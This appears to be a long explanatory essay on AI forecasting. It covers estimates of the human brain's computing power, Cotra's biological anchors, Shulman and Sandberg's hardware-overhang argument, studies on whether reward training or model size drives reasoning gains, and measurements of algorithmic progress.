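10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

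Moravec put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Scaling up from the retina is the least certain step in his estimate. By the neuron counts in the same chapter, the brain is only 1,000 times as large, which would give 10¹². Nobody knows which comparison is better, or whether the rest of the brain works like a retina.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. By his own estimate of the brain's computing power, he was right. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 83 trillion (8.3 × 10¹³) operations a second. But no one has made such a card think like a person, so either his estimate was too low or the right software is still missing.

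### How to estimate the brain's compute

The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software.

One method counts the spikes that neurons send one another through their connections, called synapses. The estimate is then

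FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

Carlsmith finds the whole range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible for the brain's computing power. The low figure comes from 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike every ten seconds, at one FLOP per spike. The high figure comes from 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving one spike per second, at 100 FLOP per spike.

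Another method, Moravec's, takes the computing power that computers need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also applies it to the visual cortex, using programs that recognise images, but gives the results less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

Physics can also set an upper limit on estimates of the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the work equivalent to one FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The real figure is probably far lower, because nerve fibres use much of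 their energy just carrying signals.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. One Nvidia H100 chip already reaches 10¹⁵.

Neuroscientists understand too little about the brain to narrow the range of FLOP estimates much. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods didn't reveal how it processed information. Much of the disagreement about FLOP comes from where experts place the burden of proof. Some assume that simple models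 of neurons are adequate until someone proves otherwise, while others assume that all the chemistry matters.

### Would a gaming computer be enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he prefers the lower count of synapses, a spike rate closer to one every ten seconds, and one FLOP per spike. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent a few years refining the program.

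His main reason is that developers need to copy only what the brain's learning algorithm does, without simulating the neurons that do it. Video-game consoles show how much computing power this can save. One programmer struggled to run a perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo on a PC with a clock speed 1,000 times the console's. In the 1990s, imperfect imitations had played the same games on PCs only about eight times as fast as the console.

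Byrnes suspects that a similar shortcut for the brain would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. Taking the shortcut also requires understanding the algorithm first. His low estimate therefore applies only after someone has solved the software problem, and it doesn't include the compute needed to solve it. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was far higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,600 times what the RTX 4090 can do.

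Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the hardware requirement lower than Byrnes does. He thinks a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes finds it a plausible objection that just processing every pixel of live video would take more operations than the chip can perform. The chip also can't use more than 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to store what a person knows.

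Some tasks, though, need far less computing power than a brain has. A program that plays chess better than any person needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano concludes that we can't be sure how small a mind could be if someone designed it purely for science. The brain's computing power may be enough for human-level ability without being necessary.

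### Memory and bandwidth

A more serious objection to these comparisons is that they count arithmetic and ignore memory. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, but he warns that memory and data speed are often the real limit. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to recompute the brain's wiring at every step.

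A synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place. A graphics chip has to fetch its data from separate memory, and chips from about 2022 could perform around 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses holds one byte, as Moravec supposed, a brain holds 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090 would take 100 seconds to read that much once, and its memory is far too small to hold it. Storing it would take 1,250 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, although a single H100 could do the arithmetic.

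Byrnes replies that people learn far less than their synapses could hold. He first estimated the total at about 10 gigabytes, the amount someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. The graphics card could read all of that 100 times a second. After a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. That would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, but a computer might be able to keep most of it in slower storage, since people use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

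The answer matters a lot to anyone who hopes to control AI by monitoring large computers, because nobody can monitor every gaming PC. It matters less to the big AI companies, because their data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips, enough to run many copies of a mind even if each copy needed 1,250.

### A lifetime of learning

Human-level AI needs enough computing power to learn as well as to run. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, which equals about ten years of that brain's computation.

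Companies rarely publish such figures now, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is among the largest training runs with a public estimate, and the biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger. The number of human lifetimes of brain computation this equals depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

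| Brain, FLOP per second | Thirty years, FLOP | Lifetimes in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |

On the central estimate, a person becomes a competent adult with a five-hundredth of the training compute, and after reading far less text. This suggests that the brain has a much more efficient learning algorithm than today's AI. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since the ratio falls from 500 to 5 if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Some of the extra compute also goes toward knowledge that no single person has, including dozens of languages and the basics of almost every profession.

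The lifetime sum also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before a baby starts learning. But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. Moravec points out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, or roughly one for every 30,000 synapses, so genes can't set each synapse separately. People must inherit mostly a general layout and a way of learning. In Griffiths's terms, evolution was the outer loop that found a good starting point, and that search resembles the work of AI researchers more than a single training run. An efficient learning algorithm therefore exists, but the lifetime sum doesn't show how much compute developers will need to find one.

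Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, suggests another reason for the gap. AI developers choose a model's size and its amount of training together. By their rules, a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years, but our ancestors didn't live nearly that long. This may be why people have very large brains that learn from very little data, while developers train smaller networks for much longer. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the gap, because he expects the brain's learning algorithm to follow different rules.

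### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra turned such sums into a forecast in 2020. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In simplified form, that happens in the first year t when

B(t) × F(t) ≥ R(t),

where B is the largest budget for a training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys and R is the number of FLOP the training requires. B and F rise with investment and better chips, and R falls as software improves.

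Cotra took the starting value of R from several comparisons with biology, called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does over a lifetime, around 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments. The highest was all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, around 10⁴¹ FLOP. For most of the anchors in between, Cotra assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how long it would have to train. Cotra gave most weight to requirements above 10³⁰ FLOP using 2020 methods, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

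Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that forecasts of this kind never work. He noted that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and he argued that they also use computation differently. A new idea could change the amount of computation required by a factor that no one can work out from biology. He declined to give a date of his own, though he thought 2050 was too late.

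AI has advanced faster than Cotra first expected, and in 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040. Known training runs are still far below 10³⁰ FLOP, yet AI systems have proved new theorems and usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. The higher anchors were evidently much too high for those abilities, though perhaps not for an AI that could do everything a person can.

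Yudkowsky was therefore right that the forecast was too slow, but his reason has held up less well. Developers made much of this progress by enlarging a kind of network they already had in 2020 and steadily improving their training methods. Cotra's method allowed for that combination, even though its biological inputs led to the wrong amounts.

### Shulman and Sandberg on late and early breakthroughs

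If computers overtake the brain before anyone finds the right program, spare computing power will accumulate. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, consider how this would affect the speed of progress. They begin with an argument from Moravec and others that cheap hardware will overtake the brain within several decades, and that researchers will then write human-level software within another two decades.

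Critics of this argument usually attack the second step, since good hardware isn't enough to produce good software. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gives some evidence for their view. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI's intelligence had not increased nearly as much. Sandberg suggests that AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

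The inventor Ray Kurzweil's figures in Edge's *One Half an Argument* support the same conclusion. He estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year, while programmers' productivity took six years to double. At those rates, after 12 years a dollar would buy 4,096 times as much computing power, but programmers would be only four times as productive.

Shulman and Sandberg compare two situations. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer large enough to run it. They will have almost no computing power left for extra copies, so AI can grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, computers will keep improving past the level of the brain while researchers look for the program, a situation called a hardware overhang. When researchers find the program, they can immediately run many copies, or a few much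 faster ones.

Suppose that one computer can just run a human-level AI and that computers double in power every two years. If the program is ready t years after such a computer appears, the best computer can run

N = 2^(t/2)

copies on the first day. A program that arrives at once gives one copy, and one that arrives 20 years late gives 1,024. Sandberg concludes that an early arrival should be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual. An abrupt arrival would be more dangerous, because societies would have little time to prepare and whoever got there first would be tempted to neglect safety.

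### The overhang that training creates

The argument has a gap because Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case covers only the compute needed to run an AI. Training takes far more compute, and a company that has just finished training still owns the computers it used. A cluster that performs 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days performs about 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If a human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same cluster could run about 116,000 copies of it, ignoring memory limits. AI would then arrive with a large overhang even if hardware had been the limit.

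Inefficient learning makes this overhang larger. If the AI had learned as efficiently as a person seems to, its training would have taken 30 years' worth of brain computation. A cluster that could complete that training in 100 days could run only about 110 copies, because 30 years is about 110 times as long as 100 days. The other cluster can run a thousand times as many copies only because its training run took a thousand times as much compute.

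The estimate of 116,000 minds is very uncertain. The cluster could run about 1,160 if each mind needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 11.6 million if each needs 10¹³. The first human-level AI may also be much less efficient than a brain. Memory is a smaller problem for many copies than for one, since they can share a single store of long-term knowledge and each needs separate memory only for its current task. But copies of one mind would share its blind spots, and if research depends on insights and experiments that must come in sequence, 116,000 researchers won't work 116,000 times as fast as one.

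### Spending on compute and software together

Shulman and Sandberg's sharp choice between hardware and software fits present conditions poorly. AI companies buy as much compute as they can, train the best system they know how to build, sell access to it and use the experience to design the next one. Software improvements therefore reach large clusters as they appear, so a sudden release of decades of unused computing power is less likely.

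Compute also helps produce the software. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow the discovery of a better learning algorithm. Even if today's computers could easily run a human-level mind, hardware could still be an obstacle to creating one.

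Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that reaching advanced AI sooner could make later progress slower and safer, because a smaller overhang would have built up. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that, since he estimates that ordinary computers all over the world can already run a human-level AI. If he is right, hurrying can't limit the technology to a few groups. But the size of the overhang would still matter, because ten times as much compute could run ten times as many copies of the AI.

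AI could still advance abruptly if someone finds a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's appears to be. Byrnes thinks a start-up or a university group could find one using modest hardware. A company that already owned a cluster like the one above could then do the computation of about 1,000 different 30-year human educations in 100 days.

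## Do AI models reason better because they are larger or because they learned better methods?

AI researchers can study the effects of size and training separately by training two language models of the same size differently, or models of different sizes in the same way. Psychologists can't make a similar comparison by raising the same child twice with different educations.

A language model starts as a network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set at random. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the parameters until it predicts the next token well. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but is often poor at answering questions. Post-training adjusts the parameters further, using examples of good answers or rewards for correct ones.

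DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so pretraining took roughly

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about ten times as much as GPT-3. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, which is 74 billion for this model. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it does about 10,000 times as much calculation as if it had answered in one token.

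A model's capacity depends on its number of parameters, its training compute and the length of its answers. Its learned strategies come from post-training and from text in which people wrote out how they solved problems.

### The same model with and without steps

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues told an OpenAI model that a juggler has 16 balls, that half are golf balls, and that half of the golf balls are blue, then asked how many blue golf balls there are. When they made it answer immediately, it gave 8, the number of golf balls. When they added "Let's think step by step", it wrote that there were 8 golf balls and that half of them were blue, and answered 4. Adding the same sentence raised the model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

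The model had the same parameters both times. To answer immediately, it has to halve 16 twice while computing a single token. When it writes out the steps, it can halve 16 once, write down 8, and halve that later. The written text serves as memory, and every extra token adds more computation. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a learned strategy that lets the model use more capacity, much as taking notes helps a person work through a number series.

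### Rewarding correct answers

Kojima's team had to ask the model for its reasoning steps, but in *DeepSeek-R1* (published in Nature), Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would learn to reason at length if they rewarded correct answers. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base questions with answers that a computer could check, but no worked solutions to imitate. They also rewarded it for using the required format.

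For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Leaving aside the reward for format, a correct attempt earned a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The training program then gave attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

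The training had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer from several attempts. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its results and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

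This is very good evidence that a network can learn to reason far better without getting larger. It is weaker evidence that the model invented its methods, because the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and the researchers admit that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Capacity also helped. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers rose sharply.

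### Four habits

The same training doesn't work equally well on every model. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters. Both started with similarly low scores on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps of identical reward training on the game, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama 30%.

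In one of their examples, the solver must make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. There are 7,680 ways to write an expression that uses each number once, though many are equivalent, so guessing rarely works. A solver might try 30 + 3, see that 33 is wrong (verification) and abandon that start (backtracking). It might then work back from 32 to 8 × 4 (backward chaining), which leaves the smaller task of making 8 from 25, 30 and 3 (subgoal setting). The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

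Qwen showed these four habits before the reward training, especially verification and backtracking, but Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of the habits and then repeated the reward training, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at about 30% to 35%.

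That last result separates strategy from capacity, because being allowed to write more didn't help a model that had no good way of using the space. But the experiment covers only one game and two small models, and size did matter somewhat. Without special training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of the habits than the small one, although it still rarely backtracked.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

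If reward training can only strengthen what a model already does, it might not teach any new reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

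Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, on 5% of tries. After reward training, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 tries. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

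The formula for Aᵢ shows why reward training has trouble with problems the model rarely solves. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, 16 attempts have only a 1.6% chance of including a success.

The model still learned something useful. A student who used to solve a type of problem once in 20 tries and now solves it nine times in ten has learned a great deal. Also, a correct answer among 256 is useless to someone who can't tell which one is correct.

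### Longer training, teachers and the 2026 evidence

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that most reward training had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some problems its starting model never solved, however many tries they gave it. This is plausible because longer training gives rare successes more chances to occur. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has about an 80% chance of solving it at least once in 100 groups of 16 tries.

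A teacher can also supply solutions that a model fails to find itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then continued the reward training. The share of problems that the models could solve within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reward training. Yue's team similarly found that a small model could solve more problems after copying the reasoning of a stronger one.

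The broadest test so far supports Yue's team. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reward-trained models with their starting models in physics and mathematics. Under tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often the models finished before running out of tokens. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Under more generous limits, the trained models gained mostly by making fewer mistakes.

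Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points. Even that figure may be too high, because only about five of 144 apparent new successes in physics held up when Yang reran the problems or read the answers. The 20 models included a later version of Liu's. At the length limit used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing answers within the limit. But Yang didn't test logic puzzles, and all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length.

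Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from reward training to a small share of the tokens in a model's answers. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model alongside its reward-trained version. The untrained version wrote the answer, but wherever the two versions' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained version's choice. These substituted tokens made up only 4% of the text but raised the AIME score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" was enough to raise its score to 13.2%, but inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substituted tokens.

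Much of what this model learned was therefore which token to choose at a few points in an answer. These choices had large effects, since the answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's.

Some conclusions from this work go too far. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reward training "does not expand" what a model can do, based partly on a fall in one model's success rate over 64 tries from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, the number in a year's AIME, so the fall may be a single problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives mathematically that improving the score on one try lowers the score over many. But its mathematical model only moves probability among a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether real training adds new ones.

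So reward training alone mainly makes small models more reliable at mathematics they could already sometimes do. Nobody has published such a test of the leading systems of 2026, which are much larger and train on many more kinds of task. Those systems have proved new theorems, and they can't have copied the proofs from their training text, even if every step was of a familiar kind.

### Twice the size or better training?

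Zhang's team also gave three base models the same reward training, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of size and method. These are the models' scores on 500 of the MATH competition problems.

| Model | Parameters | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 76% | 89% |

Reward training added 13 points to each model, while doubling the size of Qwen added only five. The largest difference was 25 points, between Llama and the smaller Qwen before reward training. These two models are similar in size, so most of that gap probably comes from the amount and kind of text they trained on.

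Size mattered more on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller Qwen scored 10% and the larger one 20% before reward training, which raised their scores to 23% and 27%. Doubling a model's size is also a small step for AI developers, some of whose models are hundreds of times larger than others.

### A very small model that solves puzzles

The most striking evidence against the size explanation comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network built for such puzzles. It has only 7 million parameters but solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

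The network starts with a guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and its current guess, then uses them to revise the guess. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times.

A good procedure can evidently replace an enormous number of parameters on one kind of task. But the Tiny Recursive Model reuses its parameters many times, so its computation is not reduced as much as its size. This repetition may even be the main reason it works. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) mentions analyses suggesting that repetition was the main reason a 27-million-parameter predecessor worked, though its designers had credited its two-level structure. The Tiny Recursive Model's skill is impressive but narrow, like Steve Faloon's memory for digits. It can't hold a conversation or write a program,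 and it solved only 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### A general factor in machines

Large language models are much less narrow. A model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at programming and general knowledge too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in their scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) had earlier found a figure of 65.6% across 12 tests. In people, the general factor accounts for about half of the variance.

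As in people, this factor need not reflect capacity. Developers with more money tend to buy more compute, collect better text and do more post-training, all of which improve many abilities together. Many models are also closely related, so 156 models provide less evidence than 156 unrelated people would.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study in which the number of parameters explained 25% of the variance in the general factor. That is about four times the share of IQ variance associated with brain volume, but it is low given that models vary much more in size than brains do. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of capacity, though, since a small model with a lot of training can outperform a large one with little.

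The general factor may also hide separate skills. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations between tests were positive, but the one between coding and hard knowledge questions was only .04. Some of the correlations were based on as few as five models, so the .04 figure could easily be wrong.

### Where more reasoning helps little

Extra reasoning should help most when a model has the information it needs and only has to work through it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

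Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that a network can't recover a detail such as the steam by writing about it if it missed that detail when processing the picture. The 73% figure partly reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only topics on which at least one model had failed. But that choice doesn't explain why extra reasoning helped so unevenly.

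Larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that counting accuracy stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as models improved at visual tasks overall. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) estimates how often five families of models would still err if their size and the detail of their visual input grew without limit. In most cases the errors would almost disappear, but in 20% of the cases involving perception, at least a fifth of the answers would still be wrong. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any existing model. If they are roughly right, these models need different training or a different design, not just more parameters or longer answers.

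### Methods that developers can copy and capacity they can buy

In some ways, models learn strategies much as people do. Both can improve a great deal without a bigger brain or network, but both need enough capacity to use a good method. The larger Llama model used more of the four habits, just as people with more working memory tend to use better strategies on matrix puzzles.

Unlike a teacher, a developer can pass on a skill by copying a file. DeepSeek's model takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so anyone with a ten-gigabit connection could copy it in about nine minutes. The copy has every method the original learned in 5.3 million attempts.

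Developers can also pass one model's methods to another by training the second model on the first's written reasoning, as DeepSeek did with several smaller models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this often works better than giving a small model its own reward training. However, the smaller model may not have the capacity to use everything it copies.

Capacity is easier to change too, since a developer can let a model write twice as much by changing a setting and paying for the extra compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes compute spent on answering as roughly interchangeable with training compute for hard reasoning problems. In Yang's experiment, for example, untrained models overtook trained ones when they had more room to write.

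Differences in capacity and method can therefore disappear much faster among machines than among people. A company whose model reasons badly can buy more compute or, if it has access to a better model, copy that model's methods. But it can't copy a method that no model or person has found yet, or simply buy a more efficient learning algorithm. DeepSeek's model made millions of attempts to become good at competition mathematics, while a student might prepare with a few thousand problems. More chips would speed up the model's attempts but wouldn't much reduce the number it needs.

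## How much of AI's progress came from computing power and how much from better software?

AI companies buy more chips and improve their software at the same time, so the fact that models keep getting better doesn't show which did more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research in his famous essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

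### The bitter lesson

Sutton begins with chess. Most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a program that relied on deep search and special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. About 20 years later, programs that searched and also learned by playing themselves succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more calculation.

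Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. But within a few years much more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that can't. The added knowledge may get in the way, because it makes the program more complicated.

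Software still matters, because the two methods Sutton recommends, search and learning, are themselves software. A computer that is a thousand times faster lets a search program look further ahead, but a program that follows a fixed list of rules would only give the same answers sooner. Sutton advises developers to build a good learning algorithm and let the machine discover strategies for itself.

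A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. Brooks also mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though any driver knows that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Developers could collect and label enough pictures to teach a network about colour, but he considers that another way of building in human knowledge.

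Brooks is right about this, and Sutton partly agrees, since he accepts that modern vision networks start with a few built-in assumptions. Brooks's forecast was less accurate. He expected slower chip improvement and rising power consumption to make Sutton's approach impractical, but developers kept enlarging their training runs for years and got much better models. Neither essay measures how much hardware and software each contributed.

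### Effective compute

To compare the two, researchers use a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency is measured against an older way of training. If a new method reaches the same score as the old one with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

Suppose that physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. Because the two factors multiply, we can divide the credit between them only on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition:

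ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48 = 1.39 + 1.10 (with rounding).

Software's share is 1.10 / 2.48, or about 44%. The share would still be 44% after five years, when compute would have grown 1,024-fold and efficiency 243-fold.

Fourfold annual growth in compute is realistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Software efficiency is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe it directly.

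### How researchers estimate efficiency

One method is to choose a score and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition. They found that matching AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. The method needs several models with similar scores and known training compute, but companies now rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that lines drawn through a handful of models have implied absurd improvements, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

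Another method is to fit a formula to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this for hundreds of language models. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 22,000 in roughly a decade. But the formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly distort the result, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

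OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though the two models used about the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold improvement in software each year.

Epoch AI's survey found that published estimates of software progress have error ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess is higher than most estimates partly because it includes post-training, which the others mostly leave out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. At the high end, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how quickly later models match what earlier ones could do.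 Its data leave out proprietary models without good compute figures. A few outliers, such as xAI's Grok 3, may also distort some of its trends.

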